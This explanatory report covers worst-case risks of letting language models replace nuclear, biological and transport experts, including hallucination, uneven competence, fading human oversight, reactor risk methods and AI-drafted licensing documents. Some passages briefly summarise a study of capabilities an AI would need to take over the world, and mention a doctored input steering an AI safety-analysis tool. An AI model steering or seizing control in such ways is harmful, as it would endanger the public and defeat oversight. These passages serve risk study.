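# Worst-case scenarios for replacing nuclear, biological and transport experts with language models

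## Which expert jobs could a language model take over, and why are their errors so costly?

A language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system trained on large amounts of text that produces text, code or commands in response to input. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. Organisations in nuclear energy, biology and transport already use language models for some tasks that qualified specialists used to do, such as drafting reactor licensing documents and safety rules, answering plant workers' questions and troubleshooting experiments. A model that replaced a specialist would do the whole job, and other people or machines would act on the result.

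### How language models work and where they fail

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal settings, called weights, each time it makes a mistake. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes both stages and a later development, in which many models work through a problem in written steps before they answer. An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. The tools may be a web browser, a file system or a program that runs code, and an engineer could in principle add a laboratory robot or a valve controller.

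Today's language models are far more capable than the chatbots of 2023. The *International AI Safety Report*, using evidence from before December 2025, listed multi-day projects and problems that need new insight as things models could not do. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades.

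Language models still hallucinate, meaning that they present false or invented content as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the way developers train and test models. The argument starts from the easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any model that writes statements can also do this task, because one can count a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on this yes-or-no task. A model can learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it has only the examples it saw in training. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least a fifth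 of birthdays wrong.

Post-training reduces such errors without removing them, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests used to evaluate models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. But in reactor engineering, a confident wrong figure can do much more harm than the delay caused by admitting ignorance. Hallucination is not inevitable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and better scoring could lead real models to give that answer more often.

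Much specialist knowledge is scarce in the text that language models learn from. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) point out that the web covers medicine and law extensively, while knowledge of reactor operation sits in regulatory filings, vendor manuals and utility procedures that are often proprietary or hard to find. They gave an open model with 31 billion parameters (adjustable weights) fourteen past US exams in reactor fundamentals, with the same 80% pass mark that human candidates faced. The unmodified model answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the exams. After further training on 3,577 practice questions with worked explanations, and with a search tool for the official handbooks, it passed eight.

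This was a small model, and leading models may do better, but the result is still relevant to what a power plant might install. Hwang and colleagues chose a model that runs on one workstation because utilities are often not allowed to send plant data to outside servers, and because regulators want to inspect the model. The model in a control room could therefore be much weaker than the best one available. The examination also covers only general principles, whereas a human operator must also pass a written exam on the particular plant and an operating test.

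High average scores mislead most in rare cases. A model can handle a hard problem well and then fail on a similar one that looks easier, a pattern researchers call "jagged" competence. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, safe on short spans and dangerous on long ones. Suppose spans of two metres alternate with spans of eight. The average span is five metres, which is what a benchmark would report. But a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. If the pylons stand at random intervals, the span underfoot is on average twice as long as the average span.

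Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to one and four metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans takes this as a reason why surprising failures persist while test scores climb. It is limited support for that conclusion, because the longest span has also halved, and with enough pylons every span would be short enough for the load. Even so, users in the model still cannot see the pylons, so they cannot tell which questions to keep for themselves.

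In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small neural networks on an invented game in which the correct probabilities were known exactly. On ordinary games, the average error was less than a thirtieth of the maximum allowed. On sequences that Tsiokos constructed to probe the networks, some predictions were off by about 25 percentage points, as large an error in that game as misremembering its entire history would cause. The positions that the networks misread clustered near the cutoffs between categories. These networks are tiny and are not language models, and Tsiokos leaves open whether large systems behave the same way.

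People tend to know about some of their own weak spots. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes part of the trouble with models to poor self-monitoring, and describes a model that kept proposing invalid chess positions even though it had already loaded software that could have checked them. A related weakness is that models tend toward familiar answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) includes test questions where the usual association suggests one answer but a physical or procedural constraint in the question requires another. A question about a nuclear plant with one non-standard valve would be of this kind.

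### Analysts, operators and four degrees of authority

Expert work in these fields falls into two roles, analyst and operator. Analysts produce judgements or documents that others act on, such as safety analyses or intelligence reports. Operators directly change the state of a physical system, such as by running a reactor or directing aircraft.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States make nearly the same distinction in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). When AI helps to design or maintain safety systems, people have time to check its output before using it, and the danger is an error they miss. They may have no time to check if AI controls or protects the plant, so either the AI must work or a more reliable system must catch its failure.

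An analyst's error can also cause harm through a long chain of events. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that studies maintenance data on a turbine, which is outside the reactor's safety systems, and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often. The AI has no authority over the reactor, but each turbine shutdown can force the reactor to shut down too, and every reactor shutdown uses protection systems that designers want to use as seldom as possible.

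Models in the same role can hold different degrees of authority. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) observed that a machine can take over gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out. For language models, this gives four degrees of authority: retrieving information, drafting, deciding and acting. The entries below are illustrations, not a record of deployments.

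| Degree | Nuclear | Biological | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves information | Finds the procedure for a faulty pump | Finds the safety rules for handling a microbe | Finds past incident reports for a runway |
| Drafts | Writes part of a safety analysis for an engineer to check | Writes a risk assessment for a biosafety officer to check | Writes a brake inspection rule for officials to review |
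| Decides | Sets how long a safety pump may go without inspection | Approves or refuses an order for synthetic DNA | Chooses the landing order, which a controller reads out |
| Acts | Opens valves or moves control rods | Runs an experiment on robotic equipment | Sends instructions straight to aircraft or signals |

The US NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* uses similar levels for nuclear plants. At the second level, a person vets and carries out the machine's recommendations. At the third, the machine decides and a person supervises, and at the fourth, no one intervenes. The plan also distinguishes autonomy from ordinary automation. Reactors have long had automatic systems that shut them down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, a rule engineers can read in advance. An autonomous system learns from data both when to act and what to do.

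A more capable model need not have more authority. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treat it as the developer's choice. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a poor one run unsupervised. Most current agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests.

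### What the three fields share and how they differ

Losses in all three fields are rare but can be very large, so there is little room to learn by trial and error. By contrast, a shop that uses a language model to handle complaints finds out within a week how often it makes mistakes. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 uses without a failure. Those uses must include the rare conditions in which a system with uneven abilities is most likely to fail, and no one can run such a trial on real reactor emergencies. The *International AI Safety Report* judged, on evidence up to late 2025, that developers could lower failure rates but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

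The fields manage without such trials partly by relying on people whose competence has been checked. US reactor operators need a licence. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the US government and accept inspection, and how key staff undergo background checks. The human factors standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, puts the user in control of the system and the automation in a subservient role.

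The other support is defence in depth, the use of several separate barriers so that no single failure leads to disaster. A reactor has fuel cladding, a pressure vessel, a containment building, duplicate cooling systems and trained operators. If each of three barriers fails once in a hundred demands, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million demands. That figure depends on the failures being independent. If one language model helped to design a barrier, wrote its maintenance schedule and advised the operator who watches it, a single error in the model could weaken the design, the maintenance and the operator's decisions. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several barriers fail for one shared reason, and the three nuclear regulators warn that such a failure could also strike many reactors at once if they all use the same AI system.

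These barriers are also the best argument for calm. In a 2024 European Security & Defence article on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence, Dan Kaszeta accepted that AI overseeing industry, transport networks or reactors could cause accidents, but thought the hazards were well contained for now because regulators and standards bodies were working on them. He was judging AI as firms used it then. His conclusion holds for later systems only if the barriers remain separate from the model and regulators keep up with the technology.

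The fields differ in how bad things can get and how quickly. The damage from a transport accident is usually limited to the vehicles involved. The deadliest accident in aviation, the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, killed 583 people and was over in minutes. A wrong rule or a faulty traffic system can repeat an accident across a fleet, though the first crash gives warning. A reactor can run out of control in seconds or overheat over hours, and its fallout lasts for decades. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. Nuclear weapons are a separate case, because the worst outcome is nuclear war and leaders may have only minutes to judge a warning of attack.

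Biological harm starts more slowly than nuclear or transport harm, but it has no natural limit because pathogens multiply and spread. A leaked or engineered pathogen might spread for weeks before anyone recognised it, and Covid-19 showed that a new virus can kill millions of people worldwide. The slow start leaves more time to correct an error, provided that someone is still checking for signs of harm.

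### How assistance turns into replacement

A model assists an expert when a qualified person still forms an independent judgement and could do the work without it. Otherwise, it replaces the expert. Advocates of these tools generally promise assistance. Hwang and colleagues, for example, envisage a "digital co-pilot that augments, rather than replaces" the licensed operator's judgement.

A model can go from assisting experts to replacing them without anyone deciding that it should. In a hypothetical office, six engineers check a model's draft safety analyses against the original calculations. Two retire, and the office leaves their posts empty because the drafts have been good. The number of drafts and the deadlines stay the same, so the remaining four have a third less time for each draft and start to check only the summary and a few sample figures. A qualified engineer still signs every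 document, and the office would honestly describe the model as an assistant.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study of AI in software security, describes the same loss of human oversight in three stages: a person first approves each action, then watches a stream of actions, then reads a summary afterwards. One cause is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, which affects experts as well as novices and resists training. The other is speed, because when the machine finishes in seconds, the human check becomes a bottleneck that managers remove. The loss of oversight may be hard to see from outside because, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes, a person can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention.

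Figures from programming suggest that people readily stop supervising a language model's work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users of its coding agent have at some point bypassed permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking before it runs commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Programmers can usually undo a mistake, so their habits may not carry over to a control room. Some of their trust may also be deserved. Anthropic argues that its automated check is safer than a typical user's handling of permission prompts, which, if true, suggests that human approval is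 a weak safeguard.

Legal requirements slow the shift to language models in licensed work. US guidance implies that only certified professionals may carry out certain radiation safety tasks, but Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that firms may have commercial incentives to use language models for such work, including report writing. A rule about who may sign a report does not prevent that person from leaving much of the thinking to a language model.

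The longer a language model does an expert's job, the harder it is to give the job back to people. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Human supervisors get less practice as the machine does more, yet they must step in only when things have gone badly wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites early evidence that regular users of AI lose skill and vigilance in this way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that handing routine work to agents also takes away the work through which junior staff acquire judgement. A laboratory or licensing office could keep its senior reviewers for a decade and have no one trained to replace them when they retire.

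## How is a worst-case scenario built?

A worst-case scenario describes, step by step, how a plausible start could lead to the most severe outcome the system allows. It has to include every point at which a person or a machine could have stopped the accident. "The model gives bad advice and the reactor melts down" leaves those points out, so it is not yet a scenario. Nuclear engineers have been working out such steps since the 1960s, and people who study AI risk have borrowed many of their methods.

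### Design-basis accidents

The oldest method is to list some severe accidents and require the plant to survive them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls these design-basis accidents. Its glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines them as accidents a plant must withstand without losing the equipment that protects public health and safety. *Accidents and Transients*, by the US advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the examples of the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel breaking and the largest coolant pump suddenly seizing. Engineers calculate how the plant would respond and compare the results with fixed limits, such as a maximum fuel temperature, to decide whether it passes.

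This method is attractive for language models because it needs no failure rates, and nobody has reliable rates for their behaviour in rare emergencies. A regulator could assume that the model gives the worst possible advice at the worst possible moment, and require the plant to survive that too.

The list can miss accidents because someone has to decide which ones belong on it. NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* describes those left off as sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they seemed too unlikely. At Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan, the plant's defences were designed for a tsunami less than half as high as the one that flooded it in 2011.

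### Event trees and fault trees

In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed that analysts stop dividing accidents into credible and incredible ones and instead estimate how likely each of a wide range of accidents was. This approach became probabilistic risk assessment. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), an NRC guide, describes it as a way to work out which accidents could happen at a plant, how probable each is and how much harm it would do. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first comprehensive assessment of this kind.

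An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, the disturbance that starts an accident sequence. At each barrier the tree splits into a branch where the barrier works and a branch where it fails. Suppose a small pipe breaks and the reactor starts to lose cooling water. The reactor shuts down, as it should. High-pressure pumps then either replace the lost water, which ends the accident, or fail. If they fail, operators can lower the pressure so that a second set of pumps can take over. If the operators do not manage this, or the second set fails too, the core overheats. The frequency of any one sequence is:

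frequency of the outcome = frequency of the initiating event × probability that the first barrier fails × probability that the second fails, given that the first has failed × … and so on for each later barrier

Analysts then add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in the same outcome. Within each sequence, the probability of a failure has to take into account the failures before it. If both sets of pumps draw from one tank and the tank is empty, the second set will fail when the first does, however reliable it was in tests.

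A fault tree supplies the probabilities at each split by working backwards from a failure to its causes. If two duplicate pumps feed the same pipe, for example, the water stops when both pumps fail or when a valve in the pipe is blocked. NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains that analysts also estimate how often people will make mistakes, given their training, their procedures and the conditions they would face. Analysts would need a similar estimate for a language model that replaced an operator, but there is little experience to base it on.

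The estimates become less certain as they move from the initial damage to its consequences. The NRC divides assessments into three levels: how often the core is damaged, how much radioactive material then escapes, and how the release affects people's health and the economy. The first level has relatively small uncertainties because engineers understand the plant's protective systems well. The third has the largest because the harm depends on factors such as wind direction. A worst-case scenario that ends in mass casualties therefore depends on the least certain level of analysis.

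The 1975 study found that smaller pipe breaks could contribute more to the risk than the largest break, on which regulators had concentrated. Four years later, part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, which was in effect a small break. Siu and colleagues also credit risk assessments with revealing the danger of a station blackout, in which a plant loses its alternating-current power. In 1988 the NRC began to require plants to withstand a blackout for a set time. Current practice combines the old method with the new. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* describes how designers can identify initiating events and sequences and use them in choosing what the plant must survive.

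### A worked example

Every input in this example is invented. A language model drafts 1,000 safety documents for one nuclear plant, such as maintenance procedures and pump calculations. Some contain serious errors. Reviewers catch most of these errors, and engineers catch most of the rest in commissioning tests, before the equipment enters service.

| Step | Invented figure | Documents with an undetected serious error |
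|---|---|---|
| The model drafts 1,000 documents | 2% contain a serious error | 20 |
| Engineers review them | Review misses 10% of the errors | 2 |
| Engineers test the equipment | Tests miss 20% of the remaining errors | 0.4 |

An average of 0.4 errors means roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one is still hidden in the plant. Such a mistake is a latent error, meaning that it stays hidden until an unusual event exposes it. Suppose that each latent error disables one barrier against an event that happens on average once in 1,000 years, and that the remaining barriers fail 1% of the time. The expected frequency of disaster is then:

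0.4 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 4 in a million per year

Now suppose that the model also drafted the documents for the remaining barriers and made the same mistake in all of them. Those barriers now fail whenever the first one does, so the last factor rises from 1/100 to 1:

0.4 × 1/1,000 × 1 = 4 in 10,000 per year

The US benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). A 1997 NRC staff paper calls this figure a subsidiary objective, which stands in for the NRC's broader goals on the risk of death. A second NRC paper from 1997 describes it as a baseline for judging changes that would add to a plant's risk. The first result is a twenty-fifth of the benchmark, and the second is four times the benchmark. The benchmark covers core damage from every cause, so the model's errors would add to the plant's other risks. If the 1,000 documents covered ten plants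 instead of one, each plant would bear a tenth of the added risk, but the chance of an accident somewhere would be the same.

The two results differ by a factor of 100 because one assumes that the barriers share a flaw. The other inputs matter less. If reviewers missed half the errors instead of a tenth, the result would be only five times as high.

The assumption about shared flaws is also the hardest to check. A company can plant known errors in documents and count how many its reviewers catch, but it cannot easily find out whether a model would make the same mistake about several barriers in an emergency that has never happened.

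Judging whether it is a mistake to replace the engineers requires doing the same calculation for them. Suppose engineers made serious errors in 3% of the documents they wrote, but different engineers made different mistakes. The result would be 6 in a million per year, which is worse than for a model whose errors are unrelated but far better than for a model that repeats the same error everywhere.

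### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Fault trees are good at finding things that break. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued that accidents in complex systems full of software mostly start differently, with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) grew out of that idea, as Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*

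An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to prevent, such as deaths from radiation. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses, such as a hot core with no cooling pump available. The next step is to map who or what controls each part of the system and look for unsafe control actions, which are of four types: a controller can give an instruction that is dangerous in the circumstances, fail to give one that is needed, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For each unsafe control action, the analyst writes a safety constraint that would prevent it.

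Suppose a language model schedules tests of two backup pumps under instructions to keep staff hours low. It books both for the same morning so that one crew can test them. Neither pump is faulty, the model has followed its instructions, and the operators follow the schedule, but the plant has no backup for three hours. A fault tree that contained only broken pumps would not include this scenario. STPA leads to the constraint that no schedule may take both pumps out of service at once, which a few lines of ordinary software could enforce.

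STPA produces no probabilities, so it cannot show which hazard deserves the most money. But it can be used to examine failures that have never happened, which is a considerable advantage when studying language models.

The method is slow and tedious, so engineers have started to give much of the work to language models. Tetteh and colleagues noticed that engineers used these tools to analyse brakes and aircraft but never analysed the tools themselves. They built such a tool and applied STPA to it. In their design, ordinary software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, instruction and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply, so it cannot silently skip one.

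The hazards they found included a doctored system description that steers the analysis and a report issued with unresolved errors. They derived 29 rules from such hazards. Twenty-one govern what the tool writes (for example, it must not invent citations), and eight govern how it runs (for example, it must log every call to the model).

Tetteh and colleagues tested whether the rules changed the tool's behaviour by writing 20 requests meant to provoke unsafe answers and grading the answers from 0 to 2. Without any rules, the average was 1.03 and 10% of the answers were fully safe. With the 21 writing rules, the average rose to 1.85 and 80% were fully safe. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The eight rules on running the tool did not raise the score either, but they had little chance to matter in a test of single questions.

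These grades measure good conduct on a small set of prompts, not the ability to find the hazards that would cause an accident. In a separate comparison, five models analysed an automatic brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The most thorough model listed 183 unsafe control actions per system, and the tersest listed 45. A longer list may just contain more padding, but a gap this wide suggests that the choice of model could determine whether a hazard is listed at all.

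The study also tested whether models could work out the rules from the tool's design. The analyses by two strong models touched on all eight rules for running the tool, while those by two weaker models touched on three. Both pairs had the full set of rules in their instructions, which weakens the evidence that the strong models worked them out themselves. With no rules in their instructions, the weaker pair covered six of the eight. An earlier run had suggested that fuller rules led to better coverage, but the effect disappeared when the team repeated the test under fixed settings, so an engineer who relied on a single run of such a tool could have been misled.

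### Joining capability tests to expert estimates

Newer methods put the AI system at the centre of the analysis. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why an analyst cannot just add AI to a fault tree as one more component. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, find the failure rate of each and combine the rates. A neural network does not divide into parts like these, and its behaviour can change with every update. Wisakanto and colleagues compare analysing an AI system to analysing a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while it runs.

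The method keeps the causal chains but gives up precise rates. Assessors work through a long list of the system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world. For each one, they ask what harm could follow if it were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They consider both incompetence (failing at something people want) and competence (succeeding at something people do not want). They trace each chain forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Then they place the harm on a six-level scale and its likelihood in a broad band, and record their assumptions.

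Broad bands avoid the false precision of a figure like 3.7 in a million for something that has never happened. Assessors who disagree compare their reasoning and adopt the highest reasonable estimate, which tends to make the results pessimistic. Wisakanto and colleagues published the method with a workbook that was still in early user testing, so it is too soon to know whether separate teams would reach similar answers.

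Much of the evidence for such estimates comes from capability tests. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) connects tests to scenarios through two thresholds. The red line is an intolerable outcome, and the yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could lead to it. The lab defines each scenario by where the model runs, where the threat comes from and which capability makes it possible. The framework calls for stronger safeguards when a model crosses the yellow line and a halt when it crosses the red line. For biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested had crossed the yellow line, and it said a firmer answer would need more detailed threat modelling.

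That gap is typical, because a test can show that a capability exists but not how often anyone will use it or what will happen when they do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) fills the gap with expert judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes the method. Analysts divide a scenario into the frequency of the initiating event, the chance that the chain of events runs to completion and the size of the harm, much as in an event tree. Historical data provide a baseline without AI. Experts then look at a model's test scores and estimate how far such a model would raise each number. They give their estimates as ranges, and a computer samples from these repeatedly to produce a spread of possible results.

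Researchers have so far applied this method mainly to cyberattacks. For the 1,000 safety documents, the equivalent step would be to ask reviewers what rate of serious errors to expect from a model with a given score on a reactor licensing exam. It is not clear that anyone could answer, because few people know both reactor safety and AI well. Those who do may give too much weight to a recent failure that made headlines, a bias that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes.

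Some teams have asked language models for estimates in place of experts. Jackson and colleagues cite promising agreement with human estimates, but they point out that the method is circular, because the systems supplying the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. They also criticise most current risk models for treating the steps of a scenario as independent. For example, a language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

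### A possible accident is not a probable one

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the chance that all ten happen is 11%. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations than to a break in relations for any reason, although the second possibility includes the first.

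Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of concluding that disaster is improbable because one story about it is. There may be thousands of other routes to the same end, which is why nuclear analysts add up the probabilities of different accident sequences. Most AI risk models cover only a few scenarios, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested treating many of the resulting totals as lower bounds.

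Even an accurate probability does not tell us which outcome will occur. Siu and colleagues illustrate this with two dice. Seven is the most likely total, but it comes up only one time in six, and a roll of two does not prove the calculation wrong. They were answering critics who said after Fukushima that risk assessments had failed to predict the accident and had underestimated the rate of major accidents. By a simple count, the cores of five power reactors had melted or partly melted in roughly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues reply that this count treats all reactors as alike, although designs differ and operators have made improvements over the years. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves the method hard to refute, since almost any single accident is compatible with a low estimate.

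Assessments can also leave things out. In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that plant assessments considered damage to the reactor core but not to the spent fuel in nearby pools, and that the NRC set no minimum standards for the calculations. The NRC has since endorsed standards for these assessments. But a sequence that nobody has thought of still adds nothing to the total. Siu and colleagues accept that listing thousands of sequences reduces this problem but does not remove it.

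Risk estimates can differ widely even for familiar equipment. Devanney, a blogger hostile to the method, compares the NRC's figures with plant operators' figures for the added risk from five serious faults. None of the pairs agreed within a factor of ten, and in one case the NRC's figure was 800 times the operator's. These gaps are a reason to distrust any single figure, including those in the example above, though five faults are a small sample and Devanney goes too far in calling both sets of numbers meaningless.

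Language models make this harder because the failures that worry people most have never happened and so have no failure rates. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that AI catastrophes have no such record and that waiting for one would defeat the purpose. They still see a use for rough risk models, because two models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank safeguards in the same order. That may be enough for someone choosing between safeguards.

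### Does planning for the worst exaggerate the danger?

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) discusses two complaints from critics who think that worst-case studies of AI do more harm than good. First, they say that developers encourage fear because it makes their products look powerful. Baum finds this plausible, but notes that companies have usually played down the risks. Second, they say that extreme scenarios distract from present harms, such as misinformation and biased output. Baum agrees that those harms deserve attention, but does not think this justifies ignoring catastrophe. When the possible harm is extreme, even a small chance that the experts are wrong is worth examining, and institutions tend to neglect such risks.

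Baum's own study shows that worst-case analysis can also reassure. It lists seven characteristics that an AI system might need to take over the world, including skill at hacking and long-term strategy, and compares them with the language models of the time. The models fell well short, and Baum concluded that more aggressive regulation might be unwarranted unless warning signs appeared. That conclusion is out of date because models have since become much better at several things on the list. But analysts can repeat the procedure by listing what each step of the scenario requires and checking whether it exists. The same procedure works for scenarios involving a reactor or a laboratory.

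A more practical danger is that planning for the worst misdirects effort. The early focus on the largest pipe break did this, and so did the NRC's rules on controlling combustible gas after an accident. The NRC later relaxed or removed those rules for some types of reactor containment because risk assessments had shown that they would not work in the accidents that mattered most. A plant owner who banned language models because of one frightening story might likewise lose a tool that catches errors human engineers miss.

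But an owner who planned only for likely failures would probably stop at the first result in the worked example, 4 in a million, and never ask whether the barriers shared a flaw. By considering the worst case, the owner can identify the barrier that must not depend on the model. Even rough probabilities can then help the owner decide how much to spend on keeping that barrier separate.

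## What could follow if models write and review reactor safety cases?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company that wants to build or run a reactor must submit such an argument to the regulator. In Britain the document is called a safety case, and its main US counterpart is the safety analysis report. Writing one is analyst work with no immediate effect on the plant, but it helps determine which pumps, walls and alarms the plant will have if something goes wrong decades later.

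### What licensing is for

Licensing requires the operator to get the regulator's permission at each stage of a plant's life, from the choice of site to dismantling. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) describe the work behind those permissions. The operator looks for hazards in normal running and in accidents, works out how to control them, compares possible designs and explains why the chosen one is safe. The documents record this reasoning, but their deeper purpose is to make sure that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it. British principles require operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards" at their site.

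Suppose an engineer has to work out how long a plant's backup batteries will last. She finds out how much power each instrument and valve draws, which of them operators could switch off, and how the batteries age, then writes that the batteries will last four hours. If a manager later proposes connecting another pump, she can say how that would change the figure, but a colleague who has read only her conclusion cannot.

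### What models already do in licensing

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day, a task that normally takes a team four to six weeks. The start-up Everstar makes the tool, Gordian, and runs it on Microsoft's cloud. Idaho and Argonne National Laboratories took part in the trial.

Experts wrote a preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor in the form that the Department uses for demonstration reactors. Gordian then converted it into the equivalent of part of an application to the NRC, which licenses commercial reactors. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the tool retrieves passages from source documents and cites them, and experts wrote the instructions for each step. An expert who reviewed the result compared it to a "Revision 0 document", or first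 draft.

The comparison of one day with several weeks leaves out the time needed to check the draft. If an expert can check 15 pages a day, checking 208 pages takes 14 working days, or nearly three weeks. A team's draft needs checking too, so the tool still saves time, but it saves less if its drafts need closer reading than a team's.

The NRC uses language models more cautiously. Wilkinson reports that the agency's tools include Microsoft's Copilot and an in-house system called SimplifAI, and that it is exploring uses in licensing, rulemaking and inspections (*NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, 2026). NRC slides describe versions of SimplifAI for project managers and technical reviewers, with selected documents and preset prompts. In its published inventory of AI uses, the NRC rules out AI as a substitute for professional judgement or legal interpretation.

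Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, already credits AI with large savings, according to Graham (2026) in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. AI's contribution is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* shows that the agency reviewed TerraPower's construction permit for a reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, against a planned 27. But it had also finished its review of Kairos Power's first Hermes reactor three months early in 2023, before it had its present AI tools. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) describes process improvements that shortened the agency's reviews without changing the substance of its evaluations. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, forecasts larger savings of 65% of the time and up to 77%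 of the labour.

Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, directs the NRC to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for its licensing decisions, according to an NRC memo. The agency applied the 18-month limit to a new reactor in Texas and the 12-month limit to renewing the licence of an old plant in Georgia, according to an earlier edition of its *Licensing Efficiencies*. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to change the rules that reviewers apply.

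The NRC has fewer people to do this work. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59 (Bloomberg Government, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026). In June, Congress's auditor, the GAO (2026), listed having enough knowledgeable staff for licence reviews among the matters needing the NRC's attention. The shortage makes AI tools more attractive and leaves fewer people to notice their mistakes.

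*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes a final rule, in place since October 2026, that bears directly on what Gordian does. It lets applicants reuse analyses from government demonstration reactors if they identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. A language model can convert the old analysis more easily than it can spot what no longer holds at the new site, because that requires understanding why it held at the old one.

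### How a model gets a limit wrong

The trial revealed an important weakness. The Department told Nuclear News that Gordian needed refinement in distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. For example, a plant might normally run with its coolant between 280 and 310 °C, with damage possible above 340 °C. The 30-degree margin between 310 and 340 °C allows for faulty thermometers and sudden surges. A document that gave 310 °C as the safety limit would cause needless shutdowns, while one that gave 340 °C as the top of the operating range would let operators use up the whole margin during normal operation.

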